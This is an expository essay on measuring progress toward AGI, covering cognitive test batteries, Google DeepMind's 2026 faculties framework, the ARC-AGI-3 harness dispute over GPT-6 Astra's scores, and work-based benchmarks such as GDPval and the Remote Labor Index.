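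Fourati also cites results from other benchmarks as support. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24% than to its arithmetic mean of 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on a different reasoning benchmark, BIG-Bench Extra Hard, which is close to its 7%. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only two models on two different benchmarks, and an easier benchmark would have matched the arithmetic mean instead. A percentage on a puzzle test also has no natural relation to a percentage of human ability.

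### Google DeepMind's levels and its 2026 framework

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, from 2023, graded systems separately on performance and generality instead of giving them a single total. The performance levels rose from "emerging" to "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult), "expert" (90th percentile), "virtuoso" (99th percentile) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). Deep Blue could rank as a virtuoso at chess and still be entirely narrow. According to Aguilera Briones, the scheme placed the leading language models at "emerging AGI". The next level, "competent AGI", is nearest to what most people had previously meant by AGI, and no public system had reached it.

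The 2023 scheme did not list the tasks. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, treats the ten abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues as an improvement on it for this reason, since they replace the vague requirement of "a wide range" of tasks. In March 2026 Google DeepMind published a list of its own. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, name eight basic faculties:

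- perception;
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions;
- attention;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, which means knowing and monitoring one's own thinking;
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse.

To these they add problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the basic faculties. The list partly overlaps with the CHC abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate heading for metacognition, for example, and Burnell and colleagues leave out speed, which they would measure separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Omitting speed alone raises GPT-5's arithmetic mean from 57% to 60% across the other nine abilities.

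Burnell and colleagues propose to test a system in three stages. Testers first give it many tasks for each of ten faculties. They keep the tasks private, vary the format and difficulty, and have an independent third party audit the tasks and results. They then give the same tasks to a large sample of people under the same conditions, with the same instructions and tools. The sample should be representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, the equivalent of an American high school diploma. Finally, the testers calculate what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

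The profile has no official pass mark. Burnell and colleagues say that a system below the human median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten faculties should do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anybody in the sample, but the researchers would want to examine it further before drawing conclusions. All the profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems.

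Burnell and colleagues also treat tools differently from Hendrycks and colleagues. They judge what a system accomplishes, whatever the mechanism, and think testers should evaluate the whole product with its built-in tools. If an assistant writes notes to a file and searches them a week later to recall the name of someone's sister, Hendrycks and colleagues would be inclined to see a workaround for missing memory, while Burnell and colleagues could count it as remembering. They acknowledge that when a system looks up historical dates on the internet, the result shows that it can search but doesn't show how well it remembers them. They leave such cases to the designer of each test and ask that the human participants get the same tools.

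Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, so it is proposing how its own products should be tested. Nothing in the list of faculties obviously favours Gemini, and the independent audit would be a safeguard. But the company says it is working with academics to build the private tests, and rivals would have to trust that none of the questions reached the people who train Gemini. OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath questions raised the same doubt.

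### What the public contest produced

Many of the tests for this framework did not exist in March 2026. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) therefore announced a contest on Kaggle, Google's data-science competition site. Entrants had a month to build tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The prizes came to $200,000, half for the two best entries on each faculty and half for four overall winners.

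Turn Bench, a set of simple turn-based games, won one of the prizes for executive functions. Its co-author, the blogger zxsimon, describes the games in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In the farm games, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes halfway through. In one game, the model Claude Haiku wrote that committing to the farm had been a critical mistake, then decided that it had to finish what it had started, and lost. In the battle games, the player has to discover which creatures beat which, and the pattern may reverse without warning. Another model, Qwen3-30B, found a winning match-up on its third turn but kept testing alternatives until about the thirteenth, when the pattern reversed.

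These failures look a lot like failures of flexibility in people, which makes the games attractive as a test. But zxsimon had only five human testers. Although they all found the games trivial, which suggests that people do well, five acquaintances can't show how a model ranks among adults in general. zxsimon also acknowledges that a model's score depends on how well the prompt brings out its ability, and that there is little reason yet to assume that success in the games carries over to real work.

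For another entry, described in *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026*, Lothian (2026) asked models to assign employees to shifts on staff rotas with between 105 and 3,360 places to fill. Lothian compared each answer with the best possible one, which ordinary optimisation software can compute. Models averaged 81.5 out of 100 on small rotas and 28.6 on large ones. GPT-5.4 came second overall with 71.4, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 63.1, but Claude scored higher on the large rotas, 47.6 to 31.2. A model's ranking can therefore depend on how scores are averaged, even within a single faculty. A perfect score is well above human level, since hardly anyone could fill 3,360 places optimally without software.

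In the metacognition track, *Prajna-Bench* (2026) compared seven models on 100 items each, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 0.58. Entries like these can reveal weaknesses that general benchmarks miss. Before anyone can draw one of Google DeepMind's profiles, a representative group of people must also take the tests, which is probably the most expensive part of the plan.

### Human abilities in machines

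Factor analysis shows which abilities go together in people, but they may not go together in machines. People who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others, so an examiner can learn a lot about a person from a few tests. A student who solves calculus problems can be expected to remember the examiner's name for a few hours, but GPT-5 got every point for mathematics and none for memory storage. However, Hendrycks and colleagues cite research finding that the abilities of AI systems rise strongly with the computing power used to train them. Models may therefore have something like general intelligence in the statistical sense, but for a different reason than people do.

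Burnell and colleagues concede much of this. They think that some human faculties probably won't matter for machines, and that machines will probably have others that people lack. For instance, language models already take in text directly, while people have to see, hear or touch it. zxsimon goes further and finds it odd to say that language models have cognitive abilities at all.

Hendrycks and colleagues' definition can withstand this objection because it only requires a machine to match a person. The ten abilities then serve as a checklist of what people can do, and it doesn't matter whether memory and reasoning are separate inside the machine, as long as it can do both. Hendrycks and colleagues also test narrow abilities one at a time, so they rely less on good results on one test implying good results on others.

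The objection is more serious when someone uses the results to predict how a system will perform at work. Decades of research connect people's test scores with their success in jobs, but zxsimon points out that little comparable research exists for language models. Burnell and colleagues say that researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to real-world performance. Researchers could test this by profiling a few dozen models and checking whether, for example, those with poor planning scores also fail at long projects. Until then, equal weights are a convention, and Hendrycks and colleagues say that they chose them to favour breadth and that other weights could be reasonable.

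### Which human?

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that "human level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them. People also aren't strictly general, since they do well at the tasks their lives have prepared them for and badly at others, such as long sums.

Majumdar's alternative is to define generality only relative to a stated mix of tasks:

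G = average of Π(τ, A; B) over tasks τ drawn from the mix μ

Here A is the system, B is its budget of time, computing power and tools, and Π is how well the system does on task τ within that budget. Two testers who choose different mixes of tasks, μ, will get different values of G for the same system, and neither will be wrong. The equal weights of Hendrycks and colleagues correspond to a μ in which a tenth of the tasks come from each ability.

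Majumdar also gives a stricter version, the highest score that a system reaches on all but a small permitted share of tasks. If each of the ten abilities counts as one task and one may be left out, GPT-5 scores 30%, because its other nine results are at least 30%. If none may be left out, it scores 0%, its lowest result.

Researchers can answer this objection by naming the group and testing it. Burnell and colleagues name theirs, a sample of adults who finished secondary school, and the worldwide scale of Romero and colleagues is another attempt. Majumdar's argument is compatible with this approach. It shows that claims about AGI are undefined until someone states the tasks and conditions, which a good protocol does.

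Hendrycks and colleagues did not give their battery to a sample of well-educated adults. They explain that a score of 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, which is more than having a college degree. The sample questions cover the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride, the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and musical pitch. Many graduates would lose points, so the average for well-educated adults is probably below 100%, though nobody knows how far below. A model could therefore outscore most of the well-educated adults it is supposed to match and still not count as AGI.

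Percentile profiles have a milder form of the same problem. Half the sample scores above the median on any one faculty, but far fewer people do so on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would. Because they are related, the true share is larger, but probably still a minority. A system that passed the median on every faculty would therefore be more consistently able than a typical member of the sample. Calling this standard "average human" would be misleading, though it may be a sensible standard for a machine meant to replace a range of specialists.

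### AGI as a contested concept

Even a perfect test with a perfect human sample might not end the argument. In 1956 the British philosopher W. B. Gallie described essentially contested concepts, such as art and democracy. People who use these words competently still disagree about what they apply to. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" has several of the features Gallie listed. It mixes description with approval, it has many parts that people can weigh differently, and rival groups know that others use it differently. He leaves open whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions, including that the rivals recognise a shared original example.

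Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current AI systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, using different definitions of AGI and evidence from 2024 and 2025. He found that the claim held up only under definitions that count task performance. It failed under the psychometric definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, Google DeepMind's levels, and François Chollet's definition, which measures how efficiently a system learns. There was not enough evidence to judge it under economic definitions. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so others should repeat the exercise before relying on the details. The broad result, that the verdict depends on the definition, is hard to dispute because the definitions measure different things.

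Scores can still be informative when people disagree about how to weight them. Democracy is one of Gallie's own examples, and political scientists have rated countries on it for decades. They disagree about how much weight to give to elections, courts or a free press, and their rankings differ as a result, but a country that abolishes elections drops on nearly all of them. Similarly, GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities in the cognitive battery, so no choice of weights could put GPT-4 ahead.

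The scores are least informative about whether a system with a mixed profile is AGI, which is what people most want to learn from them. Two people can accept every score in the table and still disagree about this. Someone who thinks a mind must be able to learn from experience will conclude from the zero for memory storage that the system is not AGI, while someone who cares about what a system can do in an afternoon may give that zero little weight. A better memory test would not bring them closer to agreement, although they might agree more about a model that passed it.

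## What did GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 show?

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, whereas a battery of cognitive tests mostly measures what it can already do. If two chess players start with the same knowledge and become equally good, but one needs a hundred games and the other a million, the first is more intelligent on this view. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) applies the idea to AGI, defined as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, runs a series of benchmarks called ARC-AGI based on this definition.

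A test of learning only works if the test-taker hasn't practised for it. The ARC-AGI tasks therefore require very little prior knowledge: that objects persist and can collide, that one thing can be inside another, that things fall, and that some things pursue goals. The designers leave out words, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go".

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a handful of before-and-after pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. However much data developers trained them on, language models did badly until late 2024, when OpenAI produced the first models that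 reason at length before they answer. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules in each puzzle, so people needed about five minutes.

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, the highest score among commercial models that ARC Prize (2025) had verified by the end of that year. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its new flagship model, listed a score of 95.0% in September 2026.

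Some of that rise may come from practice. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, it sent the grids as plain numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colour code that ARC-AGI uses. ARC Prize concluded that the training data must have contained a lot of ARC material, though it couldn't tell whether anyone had included that material on purpose or how much it had helped. A developer can also have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions. The model then needs to learn much less to solve a new puzzle from the same family.

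ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing commercial models, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The designers made the private games harder than the public ones and different from them, so that practising on the public games would be less useful.

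Each ARC-AGI-3 game starts with an easy introductory level, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra played it in a set-up that let it write code. Astra first wrote a program for finding its way through the maze, then added one for the rules of combat, one for the patrols' movements, and one that compared its predictions with what happened. A person presumably does something similar without writing it down.

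### How the score works

At a test centre in San Francisco, ARC Prize had 486 members of the public play candidate games they had never seen. Ten people attempted each game. ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions used by the players who completed it.

This baseline is more demanding than it sounds, because it leaves out everyone who got stuck. ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it included a game if at least two of its ten players finished it. A typical person may therefore well fail several games on a first attempt.

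The score for a level is the square of the human baseline divided by the AI's number of actions:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the levels are weighted from 1 to 5 in order, for a total of 15. Suppose an AI matches the human baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on the next two, and never finishes the last.

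| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | unfinished | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **15** | | | | **4.75** |

The AI scores 4.75/15, or about 32%, for this game, although it completed four of the five levels. Without the squaring it would score 43%. ARC Prize squares the ratio because it considers half marks too generous for a player that needs twice as many moves as a person. An AI that beats the baseline on a level earns a small bonus for that level, but the bonus can't make up for unfinished levels. The benchmark score is the average over all the games.

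Only actions in the game count towards the score. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, or try out a thousand moves in its reasoning, without lowering its score. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges that efficiency could also cover time, computing power or risk, and calls the choice to count only actions "opinionated". The score measures how much experience of a new game the player needs.

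### The dispute in July

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best commercial model scored 0.5%. ARC Prize gave every model the same three or four lines of instructions and no tools, and refused to put scores from specially built harnesses on its official leaderboard. Its evidence for this policy came from a harness that researchers at Duke University had built around a few of the public games. With the harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game it scored 0% either way. The harness seemed to contain its designers' insight into some of the games, which didn't help with others.

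By late July, Claude Opus 5 had an official score of 30.2%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 7.8%. OpenAI thought its score was suspiciously low for a model that had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, attributes much of the low score to two features of the official harness.

First, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. Second, once the record of the game exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. One picture of the board has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, about 42 pictures would fill the record.

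OpenAI's products keep the model's reasoning and summarise conversations that get too long, which OpenAI calls compaction. Bigio and Sanders turned on both settings and tested Sol on the 25 public games. Its score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. They also estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would have scored 48% on these games. If that is right, Sol was about ten points below the average tester, though its official score had made it look almost unable to play, and a score of 100% is about twice what the average tester achieved.

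The 38.3% came from OpenAI's own test on the easier games, which anyone can study in advance. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared it with Opus 5's 30.2%, but that score came from the semi-private games, so the comparison doesn't show which model was better.

Chollet replied that he ruled out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings if the developer offered them to every customer and hadn't created them for ARC-AGI-3. He granted that companies would then use different settings, creating "a potential parity issue", but found this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported. The Decoder read this as a concession that the official test had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. It was at least a change from March, when the official leaderboard allowed only one set-up for everybody.

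### Astra's two scores

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ARC Prize published its results for the model the same day. ARC Prize had run Astra on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model selects which notes to carry forward from one move to the next. The Provider Adapter harness uses the features a company has built for managing long tasks. For Astra, these features keep the hidden reasoning available between moves and summarise older material. ARC Prize tested Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

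| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

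Astra's score depended heavily on reasoning effort with the Standard harness, although it did better with no reasoning than with a little. Effort hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. The widely cited 99.9% is the highest of six scores all within about three points of each other, so it probably doesn't show that "high" is a better setting than "max".

A model set to no reasoning should have little hidden reasoning to preserve, yet the score in the bottom row rose by more than 60 points with the adapter. This makes it harder to say why the adapter helps so much. The summaries of earlier play may matter more than the preserved reasoning, but ARC Prize switched on both features together, so its table doesn't show their separate effects.

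Several accounts confuse the roles of ARC Prize and OpenAI. ARC Prize ran both sets of tests, and the adapter is one of its two official conditions, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* contrasts ARC Prize's "own harness" with OpenAI's. OpenAI's launch page may have encouraged this, since a footnote attributes the 99.9% to "our responses API harness". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the adapter as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. Rivals can't use OpenAI's hidden reasoning with their own models, but ARC Prize documents both harnesses in a public code repository, and TNW points out that any developer can call the OpenAI features involved.

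ARC Prize has some ties to the companies it tests. It has announced that five leading AI labs were sponsoring the development of ARC-AGI-3, and that an independent academic panel would audit how it verifies scores.

### How much was the model and how much the harness?

OpenAI's launch table listed scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Those scores came from different harnesses, which OpenAI partly explained in a footnote, but many news stories repeated them without the footnote. On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%.

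That is still a very large improvement in one generation of models. TNW's headline overstates the harness's role by crediting it instead of the model. Sol also had retained reasoning and compaction when it scored 38.3% in July on the easier public games. Astra scored at least 96.7% on the harder games under similar settings. Astra was far better than its predecessor at these games with either harness, and the adapter raised its score substantially further.

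Other results show how much a harness can raise an older model's score. Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, reports in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* that Claude Opus 5 completed every level of 25 games when it could write files and run code, writing 734 scripts in the process. The model's official score was 30.2%. However, Strands Agents was testing its own product, and the number of games matches the size of the public set, where a good score is fairly weak evidence. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

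The best-known comparison between Astra and people also depends on the harness. In the run that scored 98.6%, which used the adapter at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. OpenAI's launch page quotes Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, on the 96% figure and on Astra "effectively reaching human parity", but the harness isn't identified next to the quotation. ARC Prize's report gives no such comparison for the Standard harness, where Astra is very unlikely to have done as well.

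Parity here refers to the number of moves. The best adapter run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game solved. It also estimated that the energy a human brain uses on one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. If efficiency included money or energy, people would still be well ahead. Prices for a given level of AI performance tend to fall, so the gap in money may not last long.

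### Which harness is fairer?

One argument for using the adapter is that the people in the baseline could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. Under the Standard harness, a model loses its reasoning after each move and can do well only by writing down the right things, so a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning may look less able than it is. Customers would also normally use Astra with the adapter's features on. The adapter doesn't seem to supply any knowledge of the games, and mostly saves the model from repeating work. In the 167 cases across the public and semi-private sets where Astra solved a game at the same effort in both harnesses, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) and were about 3.7 times as fast.

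ARC Prize has good reasons to keep the Standard harness, though. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve each game, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to manage with that. A system with the breadth of a human mind should probably be able to cope with an awkward interface by taking better notes. The Standard harness also treats all companies alike, whereas adapter scores partly compare the companies' memory features. Outsiders can also read a model's notes, but ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system carries from one move to the next.

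Hendrycks and colleagues and Google DeepMind's researchers disagreed over much the same question, whether a product's built-in memory aids should count. The answer depends largely on the purpose of the test. The 99.9% score seems to be better evidence of whether Astra, as people actually use it, can learn an unfamiliar game of this type. The 62.7% score is the right one for comparing Astra with Claude or Gemini under one set of conditions, though those conditions may suit some models better than others. Neither score is fake or mistaken. ARC Prize now reports both, with labels, which is close to what Chollet asked for in July.

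It would help to know how people score under the Standard conditions. One test, which nobody appears to have tried, would have volunteers play a game in relays, each making one move and leaving notes for the next. A score of 30% would make Astra's 62.7% look impressive, while a score of 95% would strengthen ARC Prize's case that a general intelligence shouldn't need the adapter.

### Why ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI

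At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to around the time of this model. ARC Prize called the results a major milestone and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but said it wasn't claiming Astra was AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

ARC Prize bases this mainly on what the games leave out. Each game has a fixed goal, even if the player has to discover it, and the same move in the same situation always has the same result. The games are also short and use a small grid. In most jobs, circumstances change without warning, other people have their own plans, and what counts as success may never become clear. A system could therefore be excellent at finding hidden rules in these games and still be poor at deciding what to do in larger, less predictable settings.

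Dated statements mostly clear ARC Prize of any suspicion that it raised its standard for AGI after a machine passed its test. ARC Prize says that it warned at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and the paper from the spring describes the remaining gap between AI and people as a moving target that requires new versions. Chollet had gone further in December 2024, writing that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, no single benchmark could show that AGI has arrived.

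ARC Prize acknowledges that one of its predictions was wrong. It had expected AI to need many more moves than people, even on games the AI could solve. That is still true of programs that win by trying everything, but the leading models either misunderstood a game or understood it and played about as efficiently as a person. This is a point in Astra's favour, because the score was meant to expose wasteful search.

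It is unclear whether Astra was trained on similar games. OpenAI says that the settings in its harness "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3", but that statement doesn't cover the model's training. The semi-private games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes them harder to prepare for, and ARC Prize hasn't reported any sign of overfitting like the one it found with Gemini 3. Still, a developer that trained a model on many home-made puzzle games would probably raise its score more than its ability to learn other things. Testing Astra on new games in a different style would be a useful check.

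Chollet's standard also makes it easier to show that AGI hasn't arrived than that it has. In March, people could finish the games and AI could not, so the answer was clearly "not yet". But AGI counts as having arrived only when nobody can find a suitable task any more, and a failed search doesn't prove that no such task exists. Someone has to decide how long to look, and whether to count a task that only a few unusual volunteers find easy.

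### After ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 has almost no room left to measure improvement with the Provider Adapter, but it still has some with the Standard harness. OpenAI had released a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by late November 2026, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, but no ARC-AGI-3 results for it appear to be public. In that article's benchmark, language models controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The new model came first of nine, but none of them got a single piece of laundry into a washing machine. Many of the failures came from trouble with grasping objects, so they may reflect the limits of the robot's hands more than the models' ability to learn. Still, ordinary people find loading a washing machine easy, so it is the kind of task Chollet's standard covers, although the ARC-AGI series has so far included nothing that needs dexterity.

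ARC Prize doesn't seem to have announced a fourth version. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a summary of an interview with Knoop, mentions plans for a new version every year up to the fifth. In September ARC Prize said it was considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve AI systems.

Those tests would be quite different. Every version of ARC-AGI so far has used tasks that ordinary people can do without training, which is why a low score was such good evidence that something was missing. Hardly anyone can improve an AI system or make an original discovery in an afternoon, so if a model failed to do so, ARC Prize would need another way to show that the failure put it below human level.

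## Can performance at paid work serve as the test?

The games in ARC-AGI-3 leave out much of what makes a job difficult, such as unstated goals. OpenAI's best-known definition of AGI, from its 2018 Charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is close to Nilsson's employment test, and several organisations have since built benchmarks from paid work, so the definition looks checkable.

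OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work (*Our vision for the future of AGI*). In April 2026 the company published new principles that put less weight on AGI than the Charter did, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

### What the Charter leaves open

A lawyer might explain a case to a model, give it the right documents and correct the contract it drafts. The model has done part of the lawyer's work, but the Charter doesn't say how much help a system can get and still count as "highly autonomous".

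"Outperform humans" could mean beating the average worker or the best one, on quality, speed or cost. If a model takes two minutes and a dollar to write a slightly worse report than an analyst would, some employers will prefer the model. Outperforming people is also different from replacing them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to adopt the machines.

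The biggest problem is the word "most". A hypothetical town has five occupations of 20 tasks each, and an AI does some of those tasks better than people do.

| Occupation | Workers | Total wages | Tasks the AI does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 300 | $50 million | 20 of 20 |
| Accountant | 300 | $30 million | 20 of 20 |
| Nurse | 400 | $30 million | 8 of 20 |
| Builder | 500 | $25 million | 2 of 20 |
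| Cleaner | 500 | $15 million | 1 of 20 |

The AI is better at 51 of the 100 tasks, so it counts as AGI if "most" refers to tasks. If it has to be better at every task in an occupation, it has mastered only two of the five occupations and doesn't count. People in those two occupations earn 53% of the town's wages but make up only 30% of its workers, so the AI counts if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to workers. If the tester leaves out builders and cleaners because their work is physical, the AI has a majority on all four measures.

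Another problem with counting wages is that automation changes them. Suppose the AI does the town's accounts so cheaply that accountants' total pay falls from $30 million to $10 million. The AI's two occupations would then account for 46% of all wages instead of 53%, and it would no longer count as AGI even though it hadn't got worse at anything. A tester can avoid this by fixing wages at a particular date, but the result then also depends on which date they choose.

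### GDPval

OpenAI built a benchmark called *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) to measure how well models do economically valuable work. The researchers began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). In each sector, they selected the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They had GPT-4o classify every task that a US government database lists for each occupation, and counted an occupation as mostly digital if at least 60% of its tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital.

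GDPval covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, software developers and registered nurses, which together earn about $3 trillion of the more than $10 trillion paid in US wages each year. A model that outperformed people at everything in these occupations would therefore fall short of "most" economically valuable work, measured by wages. GDPval also leaves out the physical part of these jobs. One nursing task, for example, is to assess images of skin lesions.

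Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished product that took a professional seven hours on average to make. There are 1,320 tasks, and the published results use 220 of them. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the human's work with a model's, without being told which is which, and pick the better one or call it a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour. The graders could sometimes guess which was the model's, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

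A model's score is the share of comparisons that it wins or ties. In the first results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%. Tangermann's *OpenAI Releases List of Work Tasks It Says ChatGPT Can Already Replace* reports just over 40% for OpenAI's own GPT-5 and 13.7% for the older GPT-4o. OpenAI published a test that a rival's model won, which is some evidence that it didn't design the test to favor its own models. It later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

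Because ties count, a model that equals a professional would score above 50%. If two equally good professionals competed and graders called a fifth of the comparisons a tie, each would score 60%. The Charter requires a system to outperform people, so ties shouldn't really count towards meeting that requirement.

GDPval also measures little of what the Charter means by "highly autonomous". Each request contains everything the model needs to know, and the model answers once. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people at work often have to find out what the task is, and that models did worse when the request left out some of the context. The benchmark excludes tasks that depend on talking to colleagues, using a company's own software or knowing how things are done there.

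### OpenAI's benchmark of everyday tasks

In November 2026 OpenAI announced a second benchmark, *LifeVal*, which measures how well AI helps people with everyday tasks, such as finding childcare or dealing with government paperwork. OpenAI surveyed 3,995 people about what they wanted from a personal assistant. About 100 ChatGPT users then wrote tasks, supplied personal details for the model to use, and wrote the marking criteria, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra scored 80% overall, compared with 49.3% for GPT-5.2.

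Most people do these tasks for themselves without pay, so the tasks don't enter GDP and may not count as "economically valuable work". But they can be as hard as paid work, and finding a kindergarten becomes paid work when someone hires an assistant to do it. OpenAI's announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI ने लॉन्च किया LifeVal* (2026), presents the benchmark as part of making AGI useful to everyone.

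The scores are hard to interpret. They show how many of the users' criteria a model met, with no comparison to a person's performance. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, a Chinese news report, outsiders have neither the full set of tasks nor the scoring code. The five examples that ETV Bharat lists from OpenAI's post average about 96%, well above Astra's overall score, so they aren't typical. OpenAI says it spent the past year using LifeVal to "measure and improve" its models, so some of the gain may not carry over to errands the benchmark doesn't include.

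### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and testing to AI developers, built a test from freelance jobs that clients had already paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Remote Labor Index*, a month after GDPval came out. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the team collected 550 projects from freelancers on the website Upwork and kept 240, in areas such as architecture, video, 3D modelling, audio and data analysis. The team left out physical work and anything that required talking to the client. The average project took a freelancer 28.9 hours, although half took less than 11.5, and the typical price was $200.

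An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce everything the client ordered. Trained evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's work. The agent passes if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a "reasonable client" would accept it. Three evaluators vote on each project, and Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement between them. Some of this agreement is to be expected, because evaluators who fail nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they differ on borderline cases.

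In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, passed 2.5% of projects and GPT-5 passed 1.7%. Nearly half of the failures were poor-quality work, some of which Scale Labs calls "child-like", and more than a third were incomplete, with missing files or videos that ended early. Most passes were in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval.

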